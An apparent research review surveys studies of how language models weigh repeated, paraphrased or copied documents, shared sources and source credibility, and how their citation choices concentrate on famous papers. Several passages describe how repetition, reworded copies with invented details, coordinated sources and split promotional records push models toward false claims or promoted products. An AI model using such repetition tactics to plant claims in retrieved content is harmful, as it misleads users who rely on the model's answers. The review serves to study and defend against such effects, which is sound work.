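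The model may already have an answer from training, so researchers can invent the people and companies they ask about. Many models also favour whichever document comes first or last, which researchers can account for by showing the documents in every order.

### Early results on majorities

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first asked models questions without any documents. ChatGPT, for instance, wrongly answered that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*. The researchers then gave each model some passages supporting its own answer and some supporting another, which in this example was the correct one, Otto Preminger. The table shows how often two models kept their original answer, leaving out cases where they answered "uncertain".

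| Passages supporting the model's own answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Both models usually kept their own answer when most of the passages supported it, but GPT-4 also kept its answer half the time when the passages were two to one against it. Knowledge from training seems to matter more for famous subjects. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time on questions about the most popular subjects. Documents may therefore influence what a model says about an obscure app more than what it says about a famous one.

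Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, found the same tendency in Llama 2 7B. When they varied the ratio of true to misleading documents from 2:0 to 0:2, the model leaned towards the answer that more documents supported.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which of two conflicting web pages a model agrees with. They only compared one page with one other, so their results don't show whether models side with the majority. But they do show that models respond to cues that have little to do with the quality of the evidence. Models agreed with a page substantially more often if it began with a sentence saying that it was about the user's question, while adding scientific references didn't help.

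Following a majority can be sensible, so a researcher who wants to show that a model gives repetition too much weight has to add repetition that provides no new evidence.

### Saying the same thing three times

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, did this with single sentences. They first got a model's answer to a question, such as that season 4 of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, and then gave it a sentence with a different answer. The model could choose its old answer, the new one or "uncertain". The table shows how often models chose the new answer on questions about mostly well-known subjects.

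| | One sentence | The same sentence three times | Three wordings of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.0% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4% | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9% | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| ChatGPT | 75.2% | 72.8% | 86.8% |

Repeating the sentence exactly had a large effect on three of these models and none on ChatGPT, while rewording it raised acceptance of the new answer in all four. Two Llama 2 models accepted the new answer over 90% of the time after one sentence, which left little room for an increase. Rewording also raised acceptance more than adding supporting details did. Three sentences of detail raised GPT-4's acceptance only from 49% to 59%, on a slightly smaller set of questions.

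The extra sentences contained no new evidence, so a model relying only on evidence shouldn't have changed its answer. But nothing in the prompt supported the old answer or identified the source of the sentences. A model might reasonably take a statement repeated three times as a sign of what the user wants it to assume.

### One government table against two copies

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how models choose between a repeated claim and a conflicting unrepeated one, and also varied who made the claims. The experiments used 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same invented person, company, building or similar thing and differed in only one value. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other gave it as 14 August 1987, and the model had to choose between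 the two dates.

The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each option, first with no sources on the tables and then with invented ones, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" or a random social media account. The change in probability measures how much the model favours one source over the other. The researchers used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders.

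All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals (named people and social media accounts) last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above either kind of individual. This seems reasonable for a date of birth, which a civil registry should have on record.

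The models also tended to favour popular sources. When two invented newspapers disagreed, the models favoured the one with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over the one with 100 to 5,000. They also favoured social media accounts with more followers. Schuster and colleagues tested whether any large number would have the same effect by relabelling the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. So these models give more weight to a source when its audience is larger. Some of that extra weight may be fair, since a large newspaper can afford more fact-checking than a tiny one, but the experiment can't show how much would be too much.

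To test repetition, the researchers set the most trusted kind of source, a government agency, against the least trusted, social media. They started with one table from each and then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

| What the social media side contained | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 points |
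| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points |

A shift of 30 percentage points can raise an answer's probability from 45% to 75%. Every model switched to the social media claim when there were two tables, whether they came from one account or two, but the models kept the government's claim when a single table named both accounts.

A second table from the same account shows only that the account posted the same thing twice, so it should have had almost no effect. A second account might provide independent evidence, but adding one to a single table moved the models by only 6.2 points. When the table already appeared twice, attributing it to two accounts instead of one made a difference of only about 4 points. Most of the effect therefore comes from the repeated text rather than the number of sources. If the two accounts got their information separately, the models may even have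 given the second one too little weight.

A second copy may affect the answer not only by repeating the words but also by putting the claim in a separate table. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words from a single source either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. In four small open models, the split raised the probability of the answer the words supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, even though nothing was repeated. Combining passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. These models seem to weigh evidence partly by the number of records it comes in. That would lead them to overrate one press release spread over four pages and to underrate four separate tests described on one page.

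### Two attempts at a remedy

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to consider who supported each answer and how credible those sources were, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the repetition effect, but only the largest Llama model then kept the source ranking it had shown without repetition.

They had more success with extra training, which they tried on one small model, Gemma 3 4B. The unchanged model answered questions in which each table appeared once, and they trained a copy to give the same answers when one of the tables appeared twice. A second, smaller part of the training objective rewarded the copy for staying close to the original when nothing was repeated. At the end they also added an instruction to consider the credibility of the sources.

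The training used newspapers and named people, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts. In contests between government and social media sources, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. In contests between a government source and no source, it fell from 45.9 to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. So the model had learned something about repetition that also applied to sources outside its training.

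However, after training, the model also treated two tables from two accounts more like one table naming both accounts. That is right if one account copied the other but wrong if they learned the date separately, and nothing in the prompt showed which had happened. Schuster and colleagues point out that software could delete identical tables in a setting like this. Real pages rarely match so exactly, though, and deleting every near-match could remove independent confirmation.

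The repetition test also forced the models to pick one of two dates without reasoning or writing anything. A separate test of the source ranking added a third option, "Can't be answered", which is a sensible choice when two tables disagree. The ranking held. Llama 3.1 8B gave the third option a probability of about 2%, but the three larger Qwen models gave it between 30% and 60%. Some models might therefore respond to repetition in an ordinary conversation by reporting the disagreement instead of switching sides, an option the repetition test didn't include.

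### Paraphrases against separate documents

Web pages are written in prose and usually reword each other. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built a dataset called GroupQA from real web text. It has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 paragraphs from web pages. Each question comes with about nine of these paragraphs, some supporting each answer.

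For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then added as many as ten documents to the prompt, all opposing that answer. The documents were distinct web paragraphs in one condition and GPT-4o's rewordings of a single paragraph in the other. The table shows how often the models changed their answers and how many documents this took on average.

| | Changed after distinct documents | Changed after paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
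|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models changed their answers more often after paraphrases than after distinct documents, which suggests that paraphrases are more persuasive. But the last two columns seem to show the reverse, since the models needed fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to change their answers.

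The two results are compatible because Naphade counted the documents needed only in cases where the answer changed. In a hypothetical set of ten questions, distinct documents might change five answers after one document and one answer after three, an average of 1.33 documents. Paraphrases might change five answers after one document and three answers after three, an average of 1.75. The paraphrases would change more answers, but the additional changes would take three documents each and raise the average. Comparing these averages therefore leaves out the answers that distinct documents never changed.

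Naphade's curves for Llama 3.1 70B show a similar pattern. Distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as consensus, much as people find a claim more believable after hearing it again.

Part of the gap may come from a shortage of distinct documents. The questions had fewer than five paragraphs on each side on average, so many of the distinct sets probably ran out well before the tenth document, while GPT-4o could always write another paraphrase. This shortage would also make paraphrases overtake distinct documents late in the sequence. GPT-4o may also have written more clearly than the original web pages. With only 200 questions, a gap of six or seven points in a single model could be chance, although the gap runs in the same direction in all four models.

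Even if the two conditions were equally persuasive, though, that would be a problem, because the paraphrases add almost no evidence.

Naphade also reports that asking models to reason step by step changed the probabilities they gave by less than half a percentage point on average. But the models had already answered when they were asked to do this, so it is a weak test of whether reasoning beforehand would help. Asking a model what influenced it isn't much use either. Llama 3.1 70B correctly named the document whose removal would change its answer most only 26% of the time.

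GroupQA removes web addresses and publication dates, which a real search service could use to spot copies. Neither Naphade nor Schuster and colleagues tested a model released in 2026, so their studies don't show how strongly repetition affects today's best models.

### Where repetition has less effect

The one-sided sets in GroupQA are an extreme case. Across the whole dataset, where the paragraphs support both sides, only 10% to 22% of answers changed. Naphade also started with one document for each side before adding more for one side. The models then changed their answers less often, and repetition had less influence. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents now had more effect than paraphrases, though paraphrases still had more effect in some of the smaller models. A search that returns some disagreement may therefore partly protect against one much-copied claim.

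The effect also differs between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) asked four small models to act as social media users and scroll through five short feeds. One statement appeared in every feed. The models then rated this statement and three new ones for truth, importance, interest and sentiment on a seven-point scale. A rise in the truth rating alone would mean that repetition affects belief, while a rise in every rating may just mean that the model scores familiar things higher.

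Bouleimen and colleagues compared how models rated statements they had seen five times with how they rated statements they had never seen. Gemma 3 4B rated the repeated statements higher only on truth, while Qwen2.5 7B rated them higher on every measure. Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly truer but lower on other measures. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. Because the comparison was with unseen statements, some of the increase could come from the first appearance alone.

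Repetition may also do little when the documents don't conflict. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ross and colleagues, who asked models questions about fictional material. Duplicates and paraphrases hardly improved the models' accuracy, while more varied documents improved it a lot. The varied documents may have stated more of the facts the models needed, whereas in the other experiments the models had read both answers and only had to choose between them.

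## Whether models discount reports they are told share a source

In most experiments with repeated documents, the prompt didn't reveal whether the documents had a common origin. A model that grew more confident may have mistakenly counted one report several times, or it may have reasonably inferred that several people had reported the same thing independently. Other researchers have removed this ambiguity by stating the origin in the prompt and checking whether the model gives the repeated reports less weight.

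A model could pass that test and still fail on the web, where pages seldom carry a note that ten articles are reprints of one story. Without such a note, the model has to work this out from the articles themselves, which is harder.

### Copies in the news

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how often news outlets publish the same text. They sampled 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets, published between 2017 and 2019, and searched them for shared five-word sequences. At least 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and must have missed many copies.

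Of the 12,243 groups of copies, 7,550 involved two outlets and only 165 involved more than ten. The researchers classified 150 matched pairs with the help of an AI assistant. They attributed 52 to news agencies, 40 to papers with the same owner, 22 to other syndicated material and eight to press releases. Another 27 were false matches, caused by text such as identical login pages, but filtering out such text left the overall figure at 18.9%. Readers might recognise an agency story, but few would know which local papers share an owner.

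### Reprints and a note about their origin

Metales and colleagues then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, such as a claim about where someone called Ta Tasken was born. Each prompt contained one or more short reports of the claim from invented outlets. Some prompts also included a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table shows how often the models accepted 80 false claims.

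| | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with the note | Ten copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The models couldn't know which claims were false, and they accepted true and false ones about equally often, so accepting a claim wasn't in itself a mistake. Llama and phi4 were wrong to treat three copies of a report very differently from a single report, and the note that the copies shared a source hardly changed their answers.

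Gemini 2.5 Pro discounted the reports too heavily when given the note. Three reprints of one story provide about as much evidence as one report, so it should have accepted roughly 64% of the claims. It accepted none of them, and none of the true claims either. When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, it gave that answer for every claim with the note, which is more sensible. It seems to have treated the note as a reason to doubt the claims instead of using it to count sources.

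The researchers also tried replacing the note with a table that listed the same wire-story number beside every report, without any instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 1% of the claims, so it could work out from the table that the reports weren't independent. Acceptance fell to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama, but stayed at 88% for phi4. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model.

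Without a note or table, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave copied reports far too much weight, though it may have given them less than differently worded ones. When it had to choose between true and false, it accepted 64% of claims after one report, 76% after three identical reports, and 100% after three differently worded reports. The rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but the forced choice hid much of the effect of copying. When "Unsure" was also an option, the model accepted 11% of claims after one report and 59% after three identical ones.

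Llama and phi4 seem to have responded to the number of outlets. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. But when government tables conflicted with social media accounts, a second copy had nearly the same effect whichever account it came from. Models may respond to different signs of agreement depending on how the prompt presents them.

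As in the early experiments on majorities, documents had less effect when the subject was familiar. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of false claims that contradicted well-known facts only from 7% to 24%.

### When counting each source once loses evidence

An obvious remedy for overcounting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this with their problems that have exact solutions, in which a single report is right 65% of the time. Each problem had two sources with three reports each. The prompt gave the dependence between reports from the same source (0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1) and everything else the model needed to calculate the answer.

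Four commercial models answered 2,976 of these problems in late October 2026. With no special instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.1 percentage points of the correct probability on all but one or two problems. The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Both did, and their answers became less accurate wherever the later reports contained information.

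Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and all six reports say it is true. If the reports err independently, the probability that it is true rises to 97.6%. Counting each source once leaves two reports, and the probability is then 77.5%.

Across all the problems with independent errors, the instruction raised the average squared error of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of roughly 21 percentage points (the square root of 0.044). The table compares these two models with Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that answered with reasoning turned off.

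| Dependence between reports from one source | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, counting once | Haiku 5.5, no instruction | Haiku 5.5, counting once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 21 points | 12 points | 21 points |
| 0.3 | 15 points | 14 points | 16 points |
| 0.6 | 11 points | 15 points | 11 points |
| 1 (no new information) | 0 points | 18 points | 3 points |

Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level of dependence. When three reports only repeated their source, it gave them the weight of about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction therefore helped it a lot when the reports were fully dependent but hurt it when they were independent.

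GPT-6 Luna, which also answered without reasoning, often repeated the starting probability. For independent reports, the instruction cut its typical error from about 28 points to 25, although the model hardly ever followed the rule correctly. So how well a model follows an instruction poorly predicts whether the instruction improves its answers.

The losses of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol come from the rule of keeping each source's earliest report, and anyone could have predicted them without running a model. When errors were independent, giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its three reports, would have produced less than half the squared error.

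Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, which told the models that copies add nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models. But at full dependence it reduced Haiku 5.5's squared error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict rule.

All of this tests calculation, because the prompt identified the source of every report. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers described the dependence only in words, as one of four levels. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol still adjusted for it, but matched the answer based on the exact numbers in only 32% and 44% of problems, respectively. Nobody could be expected to match it every time without those numbers. On the web, a model would usually also have to identify the sources and estimate the dependence.

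### Recognising a shared source without discounting it

A model may not use its knowledge that two reports share a source, even when it can tell that they do. Medicine is a good place to look for this because one clinical trial often leads to several papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models a paper on the migraine drug erenumab from a trial called STRIVE, along with two later papers. One reanalysed STRIVE, and the other reported a separate trial, ARISE.

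GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts when the researchers asked it which of the two later papers was independent of the first STRIVE paper. But when they gave it the first paper and the reanalysis in separate conversations and asked it to assess the combined evidence, it marked the reanalysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same thing happened with two other treatments. The model did recognise that exact repeats added nothing, so the difficulty was with new papers based on patients who had already been studied.

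GPT-5.5 avoided this mistake when the prompt told it to combine the evidence by trial. For two further treatments, it wrongly credited the second paper in four of five attempts without the instruction and in none of five with it. It still credited papers from separate trials when given the instruction. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the mistake every time, even with the instruction.

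The study covers only a handful of treatments, and the repeated attempts mostly show how consistent the models are. It also measured whether the models applied the label "independent corroboration", but not how much extra confidence came with a wrong label. Some extra confidence may be justified, since a later paper can report longer follow-up or new outcomes. The instruction that helped here had the model group the papers and keep all of them, so it didn't discard information as the strict count-once rule did.

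Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap with fabricated statistics, such as impossible confidence intervals. Six models could detect the fabricated statistics when they examined them in isolation. But when the same models combined several sources into an estimate, they produced similar numbers whether the statistics were valid or fabricated.

A possible explanation comes from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They ran more than ten million trials in which twelve open models solved a problem after reading a proposed answer. For instance, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. In simplified form, their account of how the model's odds on the proposed answer change, relative to another answer, is:

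new odds = (old odds)ʷ × strength of the message

A model that followed Bayes' rule would give its earlier odds full weight (*w* = 1). On arithmetic problems, all nine models measured had *w* between 0.20 and 0.65, so each put too little weight on the answer it would have given by itself.

The formula also predicts the effect of a second message. Suppose the old odds on 137 are 1 to 8, *w* is 0.5 and each message has a strength of 10. The first message raises the odds to about 3.5 to 1, a 28-fold increase. The second raises them to about 19 to 1, only a fivefold increase, because the model also discounts what it took from the first message. This would happen even if the messages came from independent sources, so a model can appear to allow for a shared source when it is not doing so.

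In the experiments, a second message that agreed with the first added less, broadly as the formula predicts. The models discounted an identical repeat much more heavily. That fits GPT-5.5's success with exact repeats of medical papers, but not the large effect of identical reports on Llama 3.2 and phi4. Part of the difference may be that a model can check a proposed answer to a sum for itself, but not a report about an unknown person.

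However, checking didn't necessarily affect the answer. In one set of logic puzzles, the models had to assign true or false to variables to satisfy a list of conditions. When Kawada and Kellis asked whether a proposed solution was valid and let the models work through it, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the bad solutions. But when asked to solve the puzzle, with the same bad solution offered as a suggestion, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every bad solution after rejecting all of them. If a model can adopt an answer it has found to be wrong, it could also treat two articles as independent after finding that they share a source.

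More reasoning might make models less likely to adopt wrong suggestions. On some physics and biology problems, Gemma 4 31B adopted 45% of wrong suggestions when it wrote relatively little working and 21% when it wrote the most. Most of the other models wrote hardly any working even when they had room for it, so these experiments don't show what they would do after reasoning for longer.

### Whether newer models do better

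Newer models seem clearly better at taking a stated origin into account. Llama 3.2 and phi4, both released in 2024, barely responded to the note that the reports shared one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, responded too strongly. In 2026, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated almost exactly the right discount when the prompt gave them the numbers.

But these models differ in more than age. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could reason before answering. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are also recent, but they made large errors without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro are from the same generation but reacted very differently to the note. The tasks also differed, and working out a probability from stated numbers takes different skills from judging a news report.

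The pattern also does not hold when independence competes with other considerations. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, had 13 models choose between conflicting accounts in invented scenarios. Among other things, they varied whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but the newer GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. In three successive 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, the effect fell from 8.7 points to 5.2 and then to 0.4.

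Every time Zhang and colleagues swapped the two sources' track records, GPT-6 Sol sided with the source that had the better one. It had to choose one account outright, so independence could have affected its confidence without ever changing its choice. That explanation doesn't work for the newest Qwen model, which also ignored the track records, even though it could nearly always identify the source with the better one.

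Newer models are therefore better at taking a shared source into account when the prompt states it and the task depends on it. There is much less evidence that they look for shared sources without being prompted. GPT-5.5 could recognise papers from the same trial when asked, but didn't use that ability when weighing the evidence. None of these studies tested Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol on ordinary articles with no information about where the reports came from.

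### Removing copies before the model reads them

Since some models ignore notes, Metales and colleagues tried changing what the models read. Their software grouped articles that appeared to be copies and showed the model only the earliest in each group. A search service could do the same with the pages it retrieves.

The phrase-matching software used to find these groups caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had reworded. The researchers therefore added a test based on names, dates, numbers and quotations. A reworded copy usually keeps these details, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to add another witness or figure. If fewer than 40% of the details in a later article were new, the software treated it as a copy.

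They tested this on 15,084 real news articles after inserting true or false claims into them. Some false claims spread through reprints and others through articles that phi4 had reworded, sometimes with invented details to make the copies look original. In another test, two separate sources agreed to publish the same false claim without copying each other. The table shows how often two models accepted the claims.

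| | phi4, all reports | phi4, copies removed | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False claims in reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False claims in reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False claims from two coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

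Removing copies greatly reduced the number of false claims both models accepted. It also reduced the share of true claims they accepted, by about two percentage points for phi4 and ten for Llama. Llama's drop was nearly a third of the true claims it had accepted, partly because it had accepted some true stories only when several outlets reprinted them.

The result for reprints is partly circular, because the test used only reprints that the same phrase-matching software had already found. The results for reworded copies don't have that problem. But the models saw only the outlet and the sentence containing the claim, and one model did all the rewording, from 20 original articles.

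The method would also miss most of the copying that journalists do themselves. The researchers collected 63 pairs of articles that relied on the same source but were worded differently, such as two reporters' versions of one press release. The details test caught only 17% of these pairs, because the reporters had added names and figures of their own. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports, so it seldom discards independent confirmation.

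Removing copies helps little if the model accepts a claim from the first report it reads. In an earlier simulation, removing copies reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of copied false claims from 75% to 65%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 63% to 47%. Flash improved less because it usually accepted a claim after a single report.

In the same simulation, a simple counting rule with no model to judge the claims did worse. Accepting any claim with three reports let through every copied false claim but only a quarter of the true ones, because most true stories had too few reports. Requiring two separate groups of articles fails if the software misses even one copy, because the missed copy then counts as a second source. With ten copies and a 92% chance of catching each, the software misses at least one 57% of the time.

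The method fails when two sources coordinate without copying, because there is no copied text to remove. Their articles resemble each other no more than two honest reports of the same event do, and a rule requiring two groups accepted 99% of their false claims. The general reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that no method that reads only the text can always distinguish independent sources from coordinated ones if both could have produced the same pages.

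Marketing can produce such pages without copying sentences. Liu and colleagues invented 48 pairs of products and wrote four records in different genres, all restating three facts from one promotional brief. Two methods that compare wording failed to group any of these records. Software that compares meaning grouped them, but the records followed fixed templates, which probably made them easier to match. When the four restatements appeared as four records instead of one, three of the four small models tested became 10 to 27 percentage points more likely to favour the promoted product, while the fourth, Mistral 7B, became 4 points less likely.

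Information from outside the text could help detect both coordination and ordinary copying. Metales and colleagues suggest checking agency credits, who owns each outlet, how soon one article followed another and whether several articles share a mistake. They haven't yet tested whether software that uses these clues can find the sources their current method misses.

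## Which scientific papers models choose to cite

Scientists find papers in each other's reference lists and then cite them too, so a citation, like a reprinted news story, can result partly from earlier ones. But citations are much easier to study than news stories or product recommendations, because citation counts are public and researchers can compare the references a model suggests for a published paper with the ones its authors chose.

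### References from memory

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. All of them appeared online after the cutoff for GPT-4's training data, so it couldn't have memorised their reference lists. The researchers gave GPT-4 each paper's abstract and introduction, with numbers in place of the references (3,066 in total), and asked it to suggest a work for each number without searching the web.

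Over five runs, about 64% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Those publications had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the references the authors had chosen.

GPT-4's suggestions were somewhat older than the authors' references, so they had had longer to collect citations. But the citation gap remained when the researchers compared works from the same period, and also after they controlled for venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results, although their training text may have included the 166 papers.

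The invented references are a bigger problem for the comparison. If GPT-4 suggests an obscure paper but gets its title wrong, the suggestion counts as non-existent and is dropped, while its famous suggestions stay in. The gap might then reflect more accurate recall of famous papers rather than a preference for them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to replace the non-existent references, the share of real ones rose to about 86%, and the new suggestions closely resembled the earlier ones.

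In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) used a stricter check on 10,000 papers from many fields. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many references as the paper contained. Only about 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication. For each paper, the researchers compared the real suggestions with an equal number of the most-cited works in the paper's own reference list. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations. This is good evidence that the citation gap isn't just a result of discarding suggestions that matched no real publication.

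About 90% of the real works GPT-4o suggested were among the most-cited tenth in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for the authors' own references. GPT-4o had hindsight, since it could have learned which papers from 1998 became classics, while someone writing in 1999 couldn't know. But the gap also appeared for papers published as late as 2021, when hindsight should have mattered less. The suggestions were also relevant, about as close in meaning to each paper's subject as the authors' own references were.

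Newer models also suggest highly cited work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports the median citation count of the real references each of ten models gave. These medians ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano, while the typical paper in the same fields had 50 to 100 citations. Comparing the models' references with the typical paper exaggerates their bias, because scientists also tend to cite papers that are better known than average. The two models that invented the most references had the lowest medians. Sticking to famous papers may help a model avoid inventing references. If so, reducing fabrication could concentrate citations further on famous papers.

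How much models favor popular papers depends on the purpose of the citation. For *Citing Less Critically* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models, including GPT-5.1, to write replacements with real references. For most kinds of citation, the models' references had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the original references of the same kind. The gap was largest when the sentence endorsed the cited work. It was much smaller when the sentence contrasted the cited work with the citing paper's own, and two models chose less-cited papers than the originals in those cases.

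When authors draw a contrast, they usually cite recent, less famous rivals. The models wrote fewer contrasting sentences (11% to 17% of the total, compared with 19% for the authors), which gives little-known work fewer chances to appear. Live web search hardly changed GPT-5.1's less critical tone.

Among citations that the researchers could trace through a network of co-authors, self-citations and citations of direct collaborators made up 7% to 10% of the human authors' references but at most 1.6% of the models'. A model could therefore increase the advantage of being famous even as it makes knowing the author less useful. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier research in which models' reference lists also had slightly smaller ethnic, gender and country imbalances than real ones.

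### Choosing among papers with no visible reputation

In all these experiments, models had to supply the references themselves, and they probably remember famous papers best. Alemohammad and colleagues removed the need for memory by giving models 120 real papers to choose from, all on knowledge distillation, a technique in which a small neural network learns to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was unknown or a classic. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented an author surname for each paper, assigned a random year, and hid the venue and citation count.

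For each of 120 prompts, software drew 30 of the papers at random. The model then wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most ten of them. The limit was necessary because in trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference.

The baseline is a model that picks at random from the same 30 papers and makes the same number of citations. Each paper appeared about 30 times, and the baseline would cite it about a third of those times, or about ten times on average, though the number would vary by chance. In simulations, the twelve most-cited papers received 15.6% of all citations, or about 16 each. The twelve papers Gemini 2.5 Pro cited most received 30.2%, or about 30 each, so it cited them nearly every time they appeared.

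The table shows the results for all eleven models, with the HHI as a second measure of concentration.

| | Share of citations to the top twelve papers | HHI | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 146 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 157 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 157 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 156 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 154 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 141 | 7 |
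| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 143 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 124 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 129 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 127 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 120 | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 91 | 0 |

Small and older models mostly concentrated their citations less, but there were exceptions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 concentrated its citations more than the larger Claude Opus 4.8.

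The models also favoured many of the same papers. For each model, the researchers calculated how much more or less often it cited each paper than it would have by choosing at random. These preferences correlated at 0.65 on average between models, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. Models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company.

In 2.5% of the cases where a paper appeared, all eleven models cited it. If they had chosen independently, this would have happened about once in 200,000 cases. In another 19% of cases, no model cited the paper, while independent choices would have produced about 1%.

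Using a mixture of models helps only a little. The researchers measured how much the reference lists for different prompts overlapped beyond chance. Using all eleven models equally left 72% of the average model's excess overlap. The best mixture, which used only the three models with the least concentrated citations, left about 55%. The best single model left 60%, so most of the best mixture's improvement came from avoiding the models with the most concentrated citations.

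The eight human experts spread their citations about as evenly as random choice would have. The experts only had to pick papers, while the models also had to write about them. But when the researchers asked the models just to pick papers, the models concentrated their choices about as much as before.

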